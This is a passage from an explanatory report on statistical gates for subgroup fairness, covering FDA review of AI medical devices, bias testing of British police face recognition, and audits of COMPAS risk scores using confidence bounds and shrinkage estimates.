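A large subgroup can also fail. Hospital B contributed about 5,300 patients and had a positive predictive value of 51.4%, so its lower limit is about 49%, below the 50% goal. But positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If 17.4% of Hospital B's patients had the disease instead of 20%, the value would be 51.4% even with the same 83% specificity as elsewhere. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore better measures for a subgroup gate, but the example gives specificity only for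 the whole population.

It also leaves out some results that the draft recommends elsewhere. There are no results by sex, although the summary reports that about half the patients were women. There is also no count of ECGs that the program's quality check rejected. If the check had rejected recordings from about 520 more patients with the disease, and these were counted as missed cases, the program would have failed on sensitivity.

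Another weakness is that the comparison with the predicate lists the new program's sensitivity as 87%, a figure from data used during development. The independent test gave 84%. The predicate's sensitivity is 82%, with an interval of 78% to 85%. Because 84% falls inside that interval, the evidence that the new program is better is much weaker than the table suggests. The appendix on performance testing recommends testing a device and its comparator on the same patients, which would reduce this uncertainty, but the example doesn't indicate whether the company did so.

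The 75% goal is also well below the predicate's 82%. With 5,000 cases, a program with a true sensitivity of 77.5% would meet the goal nearly every time, though the FDA could still decide that it was not substantially equivalent.

### Change control plans as a gate for updates

Companies often want to retrain an AI model after it reaches the market, but a significant change normally requires a new submission. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final guidance, August 2025), a company can include a plan in its original submission. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and what effects they might have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without a new submission.

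The plan acts as a deployment gate. FDA slides on a related 2024 draft for all devices include "pre-defined acceptance criteria" in the testing protocol. An earlier final version of the AI guidance appeared in December 2024. According to Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, that version stayed close to its own draft but broadened the title from machine learning to AI in general.

In the December 2024 version, the FDA considers an update consistent with the plan only if the plan lists the change and the company follows the plan's methods and specifications. The company therefore cannot release an update under the plan if it misses its acceptance criteria. The company can keep the existing version of the device on the market, and the FDA does not count that as a deviation. To release the failed update, the company would probably need a new submission. Changing the criteria generally requires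 one too, so the company cannot simply lower the threshold after a disappointing result.

This is closer to a fixed rule than the original review is, because the company applies the criteria itself and the FDA does not check each result before release. The wording of the criteria is therefore very important. Suppose a plan for the Disease X program requires only that overall sensitivity must not fall. An update raises sensitivity by three points in white patients and lowers it by ten points in Black patients. Overall sensitivity rises by about one point, so the update passes, but the program now misses 27 in 100 Black patients with the disease instead of 17. A criterion requiring the lower limit to reach 75% in each large group would block this update. The plan should also limit how many retrained versions the company may try on the same test data.

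Updates under a plan do not immediately raise the standard for competitors. The FDA requires a company using the 510(k) route to compare its device with the version of the predicate that existed before those updates. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

### What public records show

The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises. For the 691 AI devices cleared through July 2023, these summaries contained little about subgroups:

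| Information in the public summary | Devices |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 166 (24.0%) |
| Demographic characteristics of the people studied | 31 (4.5%) |
| Separate results for any subgroup | 60 (8.7%) |
| Results by sex | 49 (7.1%) |
| Results by age | 37 (5.4%) |
| Results by race or ethnicity | 17 (2.5%) |

The other 660 summaries (95.5%) had no demographic information. At least 29 devices had subgroup results but no description of the study participants, so readers could not tell how similar those participants were to their own patients.

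Many of the studies were also too small for useful subgroup results. Among the 323 summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. If 20% of the participants had the disease and 13.6% of those were Black, as in the FDA's example, a study of that size would include about eight Black patients with the disease. Even if the device detected the disease in all eight, the lower confidence limit for its sensitivity in Black patients would be only 63%.

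Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of them (2.5%) to a registered clinical trial. Nine of those trials reported a subgroup analysis: five gave results by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity and none by language. Nine of the 34 trials had fewer than 100 participants.

Companies may have analysed subgroups for more than these nine devices. The researchers found the trials through links on the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, so they would have missed any that a page did not link to. Companies also often test imaging software on stored scans without registering a trial. The census found peer-reviewed publications for 12 devices, all from registered trials, while a search by device and company name had found papers for 272 of the 691 earlier devices.

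A company's submission to the FDA can also contain much more than the public summary. Reviewers may have the study protocol, the analysis plan and results for each subgroup, while the summary leaves out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that missing public evidence does not prove that the FDA's oversight was inadequate. But without that evidence, doctors and hospitals cannot check the agency's decision.

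The draft guidance would only partly close this gap. Its list for the public summary includes the demographic make-up of the training and test data but not results by subgroup, which appear in the example summary and the labelling recommendations. The FDA could fix this by adding subgroup results, with their intervals and numbers of cases, to the list. This should add little work for companies, since the FDA already asks them in the draft to analyse the subgroups and submit the results.

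### Reviewers' judgement or a fixed rule

The best argument for judgement is that a fixed rule treats a subgroup with few patients as if the device worked poorly for it. In the Disease X example, a study would need about 166 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients with the disease for an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity exceeds 75%. At that group's share of the sample, this would require about 277,000 participants. Recruiting directly from the group would take about 830, but that could still be slow and expensive, and no one could use the device in the meantime.

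A reviewer can also consider evidence that a single threshold ignores. A low result at one hospital may come from a faulty ECG machine, and laboratory tests may show whether a sensor works on dark skin. Missing a case is more dangerous in some subgroups than in others. Besides releasing or rejecting the device, the reviewer can restrict its use, ask for more data or require the company to monitor performance after release.

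But relying on reviewers' judgement gives companies less reason to recruit enough people from small groups. A company that knows a subgroup has to clear 75% can calculate how many cases to collect. Without a set threshold, a small subgroup may even help the company, because a poor result will be too uncertain to count strongly against the device. Reviewers who see the results before deciding what is acceptable may also treat similar devices differently, and outsiders cannot check for this when the summaries leave out the numbers.

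The FDA can use different approaches for different subgroups. The oximeter draft shows that it will set numerical limits when it has evidence of a specific problem. For AI devices, it could require a lower limit for a few subgroups where failure is likely and dangerous, such as patients without a chest drain for a pneumothorax detector. Reviewers could judge the others, and the label could identify any subgroup that was too small to assess. The company would then know before the study which groups it had to recruit in sufficient numbers.

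## Police face recognition in Britain: when "no significant difference" was taken as a pass

British police use face recognition to spot wanted people in crowds and to identify suspects from CCTV images. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, published a test of the live system used by the Metropolitan Police (London's main force) and South Wales Police. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at the system's default setting, and counted this as equal performance. Only seven volunteers had a false match at that setting, and none of them was white.

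### Watchlists and match scores

A live system compares every face that passes a camera against a watchlist of photographs. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and alerts officers when the score reaches a chosen level, called the match-score setting. A higher setting produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the people police are looking for.

The true-positive identification rate is how often the system recognises people on the watchlist when they pass the camera. The false-positive identification rate is how often it raises an alert when people who are not on the list pass. A longer list gives each face more chances to resemble someone, so the false-positive rate grows roughly in proportion to the list's length.

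A false alert can lead police to stop an innocent person. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe how the cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson, a London anti-knife-crime activist. Thompson says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity.

### The 2023 test

Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested NEC's NeoFace V4 software. The laboratory recruited 405 volunteers, mostly through agencies for film extras, plus a group of police cadets. They walked through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022, about ten times each. The laboratory later ran the video against 178,000 police custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. It made this list at least 18 times as long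 as any the Met had used, to produce enough false matches to compare groups.

This table shows how many volunteers had at least one false match, with the size of each group in brackets:

| Match-score setting | True-positive rate | Asian (98) | Black (111) | White (170) | Women (205) | Men (198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 89% | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
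| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 | 16 | 17 |

The row for 0.60 uses the looser face-detection settings that produced the study's headline results. With the settings used in the other rows, the true-positive rate at 0.60 was 85%, and six people had a false match, four of them Black and two Asian.

At a threshold of 0.56, 20% of Black volunteers had a false match, compared with 2% of white volunteers, and the difference between ethnic groups was statistically significant. At 0.60 and above, the study reported no significant imbalance and called the false-positive rate equitable by sex, ethnicity and age. It recommended that police use 0.60 or higher where possible.

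The study counted a system as equitable if its performance did not vary between groups, or if the variation was either not statistically significant or inconsequential in use. It gave no threshold for how large a gap had to be to matter. The police account, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, concluded that there were settings with "no statistical significance between demographic performance". The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) read the same study as confirming significant race and sex biases.

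### What seven people can show

The exact method gives these two-sided 95% intervals for the share of people in each group who would have a false match in this test at 0.60:

| Group | People with a false match | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4 of 98 | 4.1% | 1.1% to 10.1% |
| Black | 3 of 111 | 2.7% | 0.6% to 7.7% |
| White | 0 of 170 | 0% | 0% to 2.1% |
| Women | 2 of 205 | 1.0% | 0.1% to 3.5% |
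| Men | 5 of 198 | 2.5% | 0.8% to 5.8% |

These results are compatible with equal rates for Black and white people, but also with a tenfold disparity. If the true rates were 5% for Black people and 0.5% for white people, there would be a 19% chance of three or fewer false matches among the Black volunteers and a 43% chance of none among the white ones. Because no white volunteer had a false match, the data put no upper limit on the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate.

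The test was also unlikely to detect a large gap. If the true rates were 4% for Black people and 1% for white people, a comparison of groups this size would show a significant difference only about a third of the time.

Even the claim that the imbalance was not significant is doubtful. White people made up 45% of the volunteers in the three ethnic groups. If ethnicity made no difference, the chance that none of the seven people with a false match would be white is about 0.55⁷, or 1.5%. Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small counts, gives a p-value of 1.7% across the three groups, below the study's 5% significance threshold. Comparing only Black and white volunteers gives 6%, so whether the imbalance is significant depends on which groups are compared.

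The result for age is much clearer. All seven people were between 21 and 30, an age group that made up 26% of the walks. If age made no difference, the chance of all seven falling in the same one of the study's four age bands would be about 1 in 4,000. Mansfield does not say which test found no significant imbalance.

The true-positive rates have a similar problem. At a threshold of 0.60, the system recognised Black women on 83% of passes and everyone else on 90%. The p-value was 5.1%, so the study classed the difference as not significant and the system as equitable. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 14 percentage points.

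### How to show that a gap is small

A conventional significance test starts from the assumption that two groups have the same error rate, and small samples make that assumption hard to reject. With ten people in each group, four false matches in one group and none in the other would not be a significant difference, even though the gap is 40 percentage points. If a gate accepts "not significant" as a pass, a system with unequal error rates is therefore more likely to pass when the test is small.

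Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the groups differ until the data show otherwise. Before the test, the organisation chooses a margin, the largest gap it would consider unimportant. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least that large, in either direction. The analyst calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and declares the groups equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at 5% and requiring both to reject their null hypotheses, as Berger and Hsu describe for generic drugs. The FDA's draft limits on oximeter gaps use the same logic.

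At a NeoFace match threshold of 0.60, the observed gap between Black and white volunteers is 2.7 points, and the upper end of the 90% interval is about 6.6 points. The system would fail an equivalence test with any margin smaller than that upper end. If each person walks past the camera once and the watchlist has 10,000 images, a 6.6-point gap corresponds to roughly one extra false alert for every 1,600 Black passers-by.

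For rare errors, a margin expressed as a ratio may be easier to interpret. Suppose police wanted to show that Black people's false-match rate was less than twice white people's. If the rates were equal, the test would need about 26 people with a false match in each group to have an 80% chance of showing this. At the overall false-match rate seen at the 0.60 threshold, that means about 1,400 volunteers in each group.

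Recruiting that many people to walk past cameras would be expensive. For searches of still photographs, a laboratory could use existing custody images instead of volunteers. The 178,000 images in the test came from about 116,000 people. Someone would have to check that apparent false matches were not two records of the same person.

### The argument over sample size

Pete Fussey, a professor and former independent reviewer of the Met's use of face recognition, criticised the force for drawing firm conclusions from seven false matches. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* quotes him calling this "a weak statistical basis" for universal claims. The Met had continued to use the system, noting that it showed no statistically significant bias at match thresholds of 0.60 or above.

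The laboratory wrote in the study that the number and mix of volunteers were sufficient to test equitability. The long watchlist did make the test more sensitive, and there were enough volunteers to reveal the gap at 0.56, but that does not mean there were enough to rule out an important gap at 0.60.

The best defence of the police is that false alerts are rare. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, the Met's live system produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25. Ten were false, and the false-positive rate was 0.0003%. At that rate, even a large ratio between groups' false-positive rates would mean few extra stops.

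But POST gives the setting as 0.60, and these figures are far better than the laboratory predicted for that setting. They imply about 3.3 million scanned faces, which would have produced about 550 false alerts at the predicted rate of 1 in 6,000 for a 10,000-image watchlist. Shorter watchlists, a stricter setting or a different way of counting faces could explain the difference. The low total makes the system look safer for everyone, but ten false alerts are too few to measure a gap between groups.

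### The national database

After an incident, police also search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images, to identify people in photographs and video. The software returns a list of possible matches, and trained staff compare the faces. The risk here is that police may wrongly treat someone in the database as a suspect.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that the database uses, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, on the photographs collected in 2022. The test included 3,914 searches for people who had no photograph among the roughly 180,000 reference images, and 3,513 for people who did. Cognitec's scores are on a different scale from NEC's.

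| Group | False positives at 0.85 | False positives at 0.80 | False positives at 0.70 | True positives at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 90.5% |

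At a threshold of 0.80, the false-positive rate for Black women was almost 100 times that for white women. This ratio is unreliable, because the 0.1% rate for white women comes from only about one false positive. But the laboratory's standard error gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 15% for Black women, so their rate is clearly high.

At the 0.85 setting, the laboratory called the differences too small to be statistically significant. The 1.2% rate for Black women still represents about seven false positives, compared with none for white people. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the true-positive rate was 87% for Black people, 91% for white people and 98% for Asian people, and these differences were significant. None of the five settings tested gave all groups equal results on both measures.

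The laboratory also noted that the mix of people police search for can affect the candidate lists more than bias in the software does, but its own example shows that the software still matters. It adjusted the searches to match police arrest figures for the six groups. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the top-ranked false candidates at 0.70, while White men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of those candidates.

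### A stricter setting lasted a month

Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the laboratory's results became public. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher minimum match score, which its documents say significantly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

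At the current volume of about 25,000 searches a month, that would be 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. Some of those matches would have been wrong, so this figure does not show how many useful leads police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.90 removed all the false positives and lowered the true-positive rate only from 99.0% to 91.9%. Real CCTV images are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs, so a stricter setting could discard many more correct matches. To judge the trade-off, police would need to follow up a sample of the lost matches and count how many were correct in each group.

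The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which setting they now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says the system finds a true match in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the rate at a setting of 0.85 was 97.4%, so the operational setting is probably 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false positives are large. The real database is about 100 times the size of the test database, which should produce more false matches at any given setting.

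The data protection regulator, the ICO, was not told either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its software had significantly reduced bias, but the database was still running version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9.

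### Human checks and new software in 2026

The Home Office relies on trained staff to catch false matches, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. A police inspectorate report in November 2026 found weaknesses in these checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes its finding that some investigators did not know the results were intelligence, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results. Inspectors also said the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

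CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), which also covers the inspection, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The figure under the stricter setting was 14%, although the two percentages may not cover exactly the same searches.

Essex Police suspended its live face recognition system after academics found that it was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirmed the pause in March.

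The government plans to replace the database software with an algorithm from Idemia. In December 2025 the Home Office said the algorithm could run at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) presented this as proof that the algorithm was "without bias". The National Physical Laboratory (2025) had tested it on the same 2022 dataset. Even if none of the 111 Black volunteers had a false match, the rule of three would allow for false matches for up to 2.7% of people under the test conditions. That result could be good enough for release, but it cannot prove that there is no bias.

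The Home Office now plans a legal code of practice and a watchdog that can seek court orders against forces that break the rules. It also says police technologies must be independently tested for bias. The code could require an equivalence test instead of accepting a non-significant difference as a pass. The test would have to use the same match-score setting as the police, and the code should limit each group's false-positive rate as well as the gap between groups.

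## COMPAS risk scores: bounds for many small and overlapping groups

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10, and its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), labels 1–4 "low" risk, 5–7 "medium" and 8–10 "high". Journalists at the US newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them to later criminal records and published the data, which fairness researchers have used ever since. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The false-positive rate, which is the share of people who had such a score among those who did not reoffend within two years, was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

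Black and white defendants are both large groups in the data. The statistics get much harder when a court also wants to know about young Black women, or older Hispanic men with a felony charge.

### How quickly the groups shrink

One version of the COMPAS dataset has 6,172 people. Responsibly's *Demo*, which analyses that version, counts 1,175 women, including 482 white, 82 Hispanic, two Asian and two Native American women. Adding age and criminal record divides these groups further. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) lists 31 white women under 25 with no prior offences, and ten Asian defendants aged 25 or over with felony charges. The smallest COMPAS group in a table in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) is six Native American men aged 25 to 45.

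Combining more features produces more groups, with fewer people in each. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) divides defendants into six races, three age bands and two sexes, then tests every combination of two or three features. These features define 83 possible groups, and adding the type of charge would make 251.

A false-positive rate also uses only the people who did not reoffend, about 54% of the file. If that share held for the 31 young white women, about 17 of them would not have reoffended. If the score wrongly marked five of those 17 as risky, the observed false-positive rate would be 29%, but the exact one-sided 95% upper bound would be 52%. The group's true rate could easily be much higher than average without the data showing it.

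### Fairness gerrymandering

A court that checks race and sex separately avoids small groups, but it can miss unfair treatment of combinations of the two. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a classifier that gives a positive result to every Black man and every white woman, and to nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, half of each race and half of each sex get a positive result, so the classifier looks fair in both checks.

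The table gives a milder version, with invented false-positive rates and four groups of equal size:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| White | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Both races | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A gate that allows a rate of up to 40% for each race and each sex would release this system, even though half the people are in a group with a rate of 50%. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data.

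No gate can protect every conceivable group, because one such group consists of exactly the people the system got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the groups to those that a fixed set of rules can define from protected features such as race and sex. When measuring fairness, they also multiply each gap by the group's share of the population. A 40-point gap for a group that makes up 1% of the population counts as only 0.4 points, so a gate based on this measure could pass a system that fails a small group badly.

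### One bound for every group at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to put a confidence bound on every group, with a stated chance that all the bounds are correct together. For a false-positive rate, the analyst would do the following:

1. Calculate each group's gap, which is its false-positive rate minus the overall rate.
2. Resample the whole dataset with replacement and recalculate all the gaps.
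3. Divide the change in each gap by the standard error expected for a group of that size, and record the largest result across all groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the multiplier.
5. Set each group's bound at its observed gap plus or minus the multiplier times its standard error.

The multiplier covers the most extreme group in each resample, so it also covers the others. It would be about 1.6 for a single group and about 3.1 for 48 unrelated groups. The larger multiplier makes the margin nearly twice as wide, and narrowing it to the single-group width would take about three and a half times as much data. The multiplier is smaller when groups overlap, because they share people and their results move together. A Bonferroni correction does not account for this overlap.

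Very small groups need special treatment because their resampled results are unstable. Cherian and Candès set a cut-off at 1% of the data in their experiments. Below it, the margin is inversely proportional to the square of the group's size. If a group with 1% of the data has a margin of 15 points, a group half as large has a margin of 60, which is useless. The method gives every group a bound, but the bound for a group of six people is uninformative.

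The guarantee is also only approximate in small datasets. In one simulation with a nominal level of 90%, all the bounds held simultaneously 84% of the time with 100 cases, 81% with 200 and 88% with 1,600. A gate that relied on these bounds with 200 cases would therefore have a 19% chance of using at least one wrong bound, nearly twice the intended 10%. The method certified 15% of the groups that truly met a performance limit with 100 cases, and 74% with 1,600.

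As with the twelve slices, a pass-all gate does not need simultaneous bounds, but an organisation that wants to name the groups that passed can use them. Simultaneous bounds also let an analyst search the results for a weak group and report its bound without collecting new data, provided the group belongs to a family fixed in advance. In another simulation, Cherian and Candès checked prediction ranges designed to contain the true value 90% of the time. Across 1,275 overlapping intervals of the input variable, they could say with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1.

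Li and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning*, offer a similar guarantee for clinical trials. A program ranks patients by expected benefit, and the researcher chooses how many of the top-ranked patients to include after seeing the results. In large samples, the lower bound on these patients' average benefit remains valid for any cut-off.

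### Flagging a group and certifying it

Certifying a group means claiming that the system performs well enough for it, and flagging a group means claiming that the system performs too badly for it. A small group may be neither certified nor flagged, as in the twelve-slice example.

Cherian and Candès control different error rates for certificates and flags. They limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, because people may rely on it when they use the system. For flags, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share that are false, because a false flag usually leads only to an unnecessary investigation. In tests of a model that predicted incomes from census data, the share of false flags stayed well below the 10% limit at every sample size.

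A deployment gate needs certificates, because releasing a system whenever no group is flagged would repeat the mistake in the British face-recognition test, where a lack of significant differences counted as a pass. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) gives a method for both certifying and flagging groups without the bootstrap, which reduces the computing time but not the number of people needed.

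### What the audit of COMPAS found

Cherian and Candès examined 6,781 defendants in 48 groups defined by race, sex and age (one figure caption gives 58 groups). They flagged groups whose false-positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, limiting the expected share of false flags to 10%. Among Black defendants, the flags were concentrated on younger people. But the method also flagged nearly every other group under 25, so an audit by race alone would have missed much of the pattern.

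Northpointe had defended COMPAS on a different measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of people marked as risky who reoffend. The audit certified with 90% confidence that this value was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. It flagged three groups as more than five points below average: women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the flags may reflect a single problem. ProPublica had also found that women rated high-risk reoffended less often than men rated high-risk (47.5% against 61.2%).

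If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't have the same predictive value, false-positive rate and rate of missed reoffenders for both. For example, if it flags the same share of reoffenders in each group with the same predictive value, the group with the higher reoffending rate must have a higher false-positive rate. A gate that required all three measures to be equal for every group would block almost any score. The court has to decide which errors matter most and set limits for those.

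The published data also contain an error that confidence bounds can't account for, since they allow only for chance. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the two-year file wrongly includes 998 people who reoffended. ProPublica removed people screened after 1 April 2014 who did not reoffend, because there was too little time to follow them for two years, but kept those who did. This raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts predictive values, but it doesn't change false-positive rates, which use only people who did not reoffend. The flags for young defendants are therefore more trustworthy than the results for predictive value.

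### Borrowing information from similar groups

An analyst can also estimate a small group's result partly from other groups. If a dataset has few Black women over 60, for example, results for younger Black women and for older women of other races may help estimate theirs. Statisticians call this borrowing strength, or shrinkage, the latter because it pulls extreme estimates towards the average.

In a simple version, the pooled estimate is

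m + w × (observed rate − m), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n).

Here m is the average across groups, τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true rates, and σ²/n is the chance variation in a group of n people. A large group has a weight w close to 1, so its estimate is close to its own result, while a tiny group's estimate stays close to the average.

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, fitted a statistical model to the scores that a medical program gave to different kinds of patient, then calculated each group's performance from the fitted model. They tested this method on simulated heart-risk scores and on real hospital admissions of people with diabetes, comparing estimates from small samples with results from the full data. In all six simulated settings, at least one version of the method was more accurate than using each group's data alone, and estimates improved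 most for the smallest groups.

When performance depended on combinations of features, a model that only added up their separate effects had much larger errors in AUC than the ordinary estimates, even for some larger groups. The intervals were also slightly too narrow. Miller and colleagues recommend checking how well the model predicts held-out data and using the ordinary estimate if it predicts poorly.

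*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses the same diabetes data. Its samples of 5,000 had 32 groups by race, age and sex. Eight of these groups had fewer than ten people, and the group of Hispanic women over 80 had only six. The regression includes effects for race, age and sex and a separate term for each combination, but shrinks terms that the data do not clearly support.

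This regression and two simpler shrinkage methods were much more accurate than the ordinary estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The regression's confidence intervals had about the right coverage, but those from the method of Miller and colleagues missed the true value too often.

The regression improved accuracy much more than certainty. Its intervals were at most 20% narrower than the ordinary ones, about what an analyst would get from 56% more data. For a group of six people, that is like having data on nine or ten, which is still far too few for most gates.

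### How pooling can hide the group that differs

Suppose a gate requires the upper bound on each group's false-positive rate to be at most 45%. The average rate is 30%, and the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points. One group has 20 people who did not reoffend, and the score wrongly marks 12 of them as risky, a rate of 60%. The formula gives that rate a weight of only 0.19, so the pooled estimate is 36%. The pooled 95% upper bound is 43%, so the group passes.

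The table shows how often this group would pass, depending on its true rate:

| True false-positive rate | Gate on the exact upper bound | Gate on the pooled upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, the average | 24% | over 99% |
| 45%, at the limit | 1.9% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.03% | 75% |

For a typical group, pooling cuts the usual error from about ten points to 4.5 and prevents most false blocks. But it passes a group with a true rate of 60% three times out of four. The model assumes that rates differ by about five points, so it gives almost no probability to a group 30 points above average and attributes a result like 12 out of 20 to chance. The 95% level describes performance across many groups that fit this assumption, not the error rate for each group.

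A regression that adds separate effects for race and sex has the same weakness. For the gerrymandering table, it would predict 30% in all four groups, because neither feature has any effect on its own. Herlihy and colleagues include a term for each combination to avoid this, but the method tends to shrink that term to zero in a very small group.

Their test of five commercial speech-recognition systems, on 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers, gives a real example of shrinkage. Black men had the highest error rates, and the regression pulled those rates down towards the mean. The shrinkage was stronger when the team counted speakers instead of recordings, which is statistically correct but leaves less data in each group.

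Pooled estimates are therefore better for deciding where to collect more data than for certifying a group. A gate that does use them should also require the group's own error rate to be below the limit. In the example, this rule would stop the group with 12 errors out of 20. It is still much weaker than an exact bound, because a group with a true rate of 45% would pass it about 41% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the exact bound.

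### A strict gate beside a pooled one

In *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies*, Acharya and Yener (2026) compared a strict bound with pooling on health data. They grouped people by medical characteristics and estimated how much each group might benefit from changes such as lower blood sugar. A hypothetical programme could help 70% of those eligible, and a gate decided which groups could take part. The gates applied to estimated benefits, not to the accuracy of a diagnostic program.

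The strict gate required a positive lower bound by the empirical Bernstein method, with a correction for the number of groups. This type of bound works for any measurement with a known range and does not assume a normal curve. For values between 0 and 1, its usual form is

L = average − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7 ln(2/δ) ÷ (3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance and δ is the error rate. The price of so few assumptions is a wide margin. For 90 right answers out of 100, the 95% lower bound is 73%, compared with 83.6% by the exact method. Correcting for five groups lowers it to 68%.

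The pooled gate used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which shrinks each group's estimated benefit towards those of the other groups. Its selections were generally the same as those made with no gate. The empirical Bernstein gate was stricter and sometimes left nobody in the programme.

The study can't show which gate made better decisions, because nobody knows how much each person would have benefited. None of the differences between the subgroup policies remained statistically significant after correction. But a pooled gate that rarely changes a decision offers little protection, and an empirical Bernstein gate may need far more data than a health service has. For yes-or-no results, the exact bound is better because it gives the same protection with a narrower margin.

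### When a group is too small to certify

Suppose Broward County required the upper confidence bound on every group's false-positive rate to be at most 45%. Even with no false positives, a group would need at least six people who did not reoffend to pass. The file has only two Asian women, so that group could not pass whatever their scores were.

**Blocking the system for everyone** gives the developer the strongest reason to find more data, but it also lets a group of two people stop a system that might help thousands of others. If the system is better than current practice, the delay leaves them all worse off.

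One option is to **collect more data**. By the normal approximation, a group with a true rate of 30% needs about 65 people who did not reoffend for an 80% chance of passing. The file has about 45 Hispanic women who did not reoffend from 15 months of screening, so the county could reach 65 in under two years, plus two years of follow-up. The file has only about six Native American defendants who did not reoffend, and at that rate reaching 65 would take more than 13 years. Combining records from several counties would be faster, if their defendants and policing are similar enough. The developer or the county would pay for the work, and defendants would wait longer for any benefit.

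**Excluding the group from use** would mean that judges decide its members' cases without the score. Members would avoid the score's unknown errors but still face judges' own errors. The developer loses few customers by leaving out a small group, so it has little reason to finish the testing unless the gate sets a deadline.

**Releasing the scores with a warning** puts most of the risk on the group's members, who may stay in jail because of a wrong score. The public also bears some risk if a score is too low. A warning helps only if judges know what to do with it. ProPublica warned that officials might overlook that women rated high-risk reoffend less often than men with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

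Herlihy and colleagues write that analysts often leave small groups out or merge them into a category such as "other". The system is then used on these people without a certificate or a warning.

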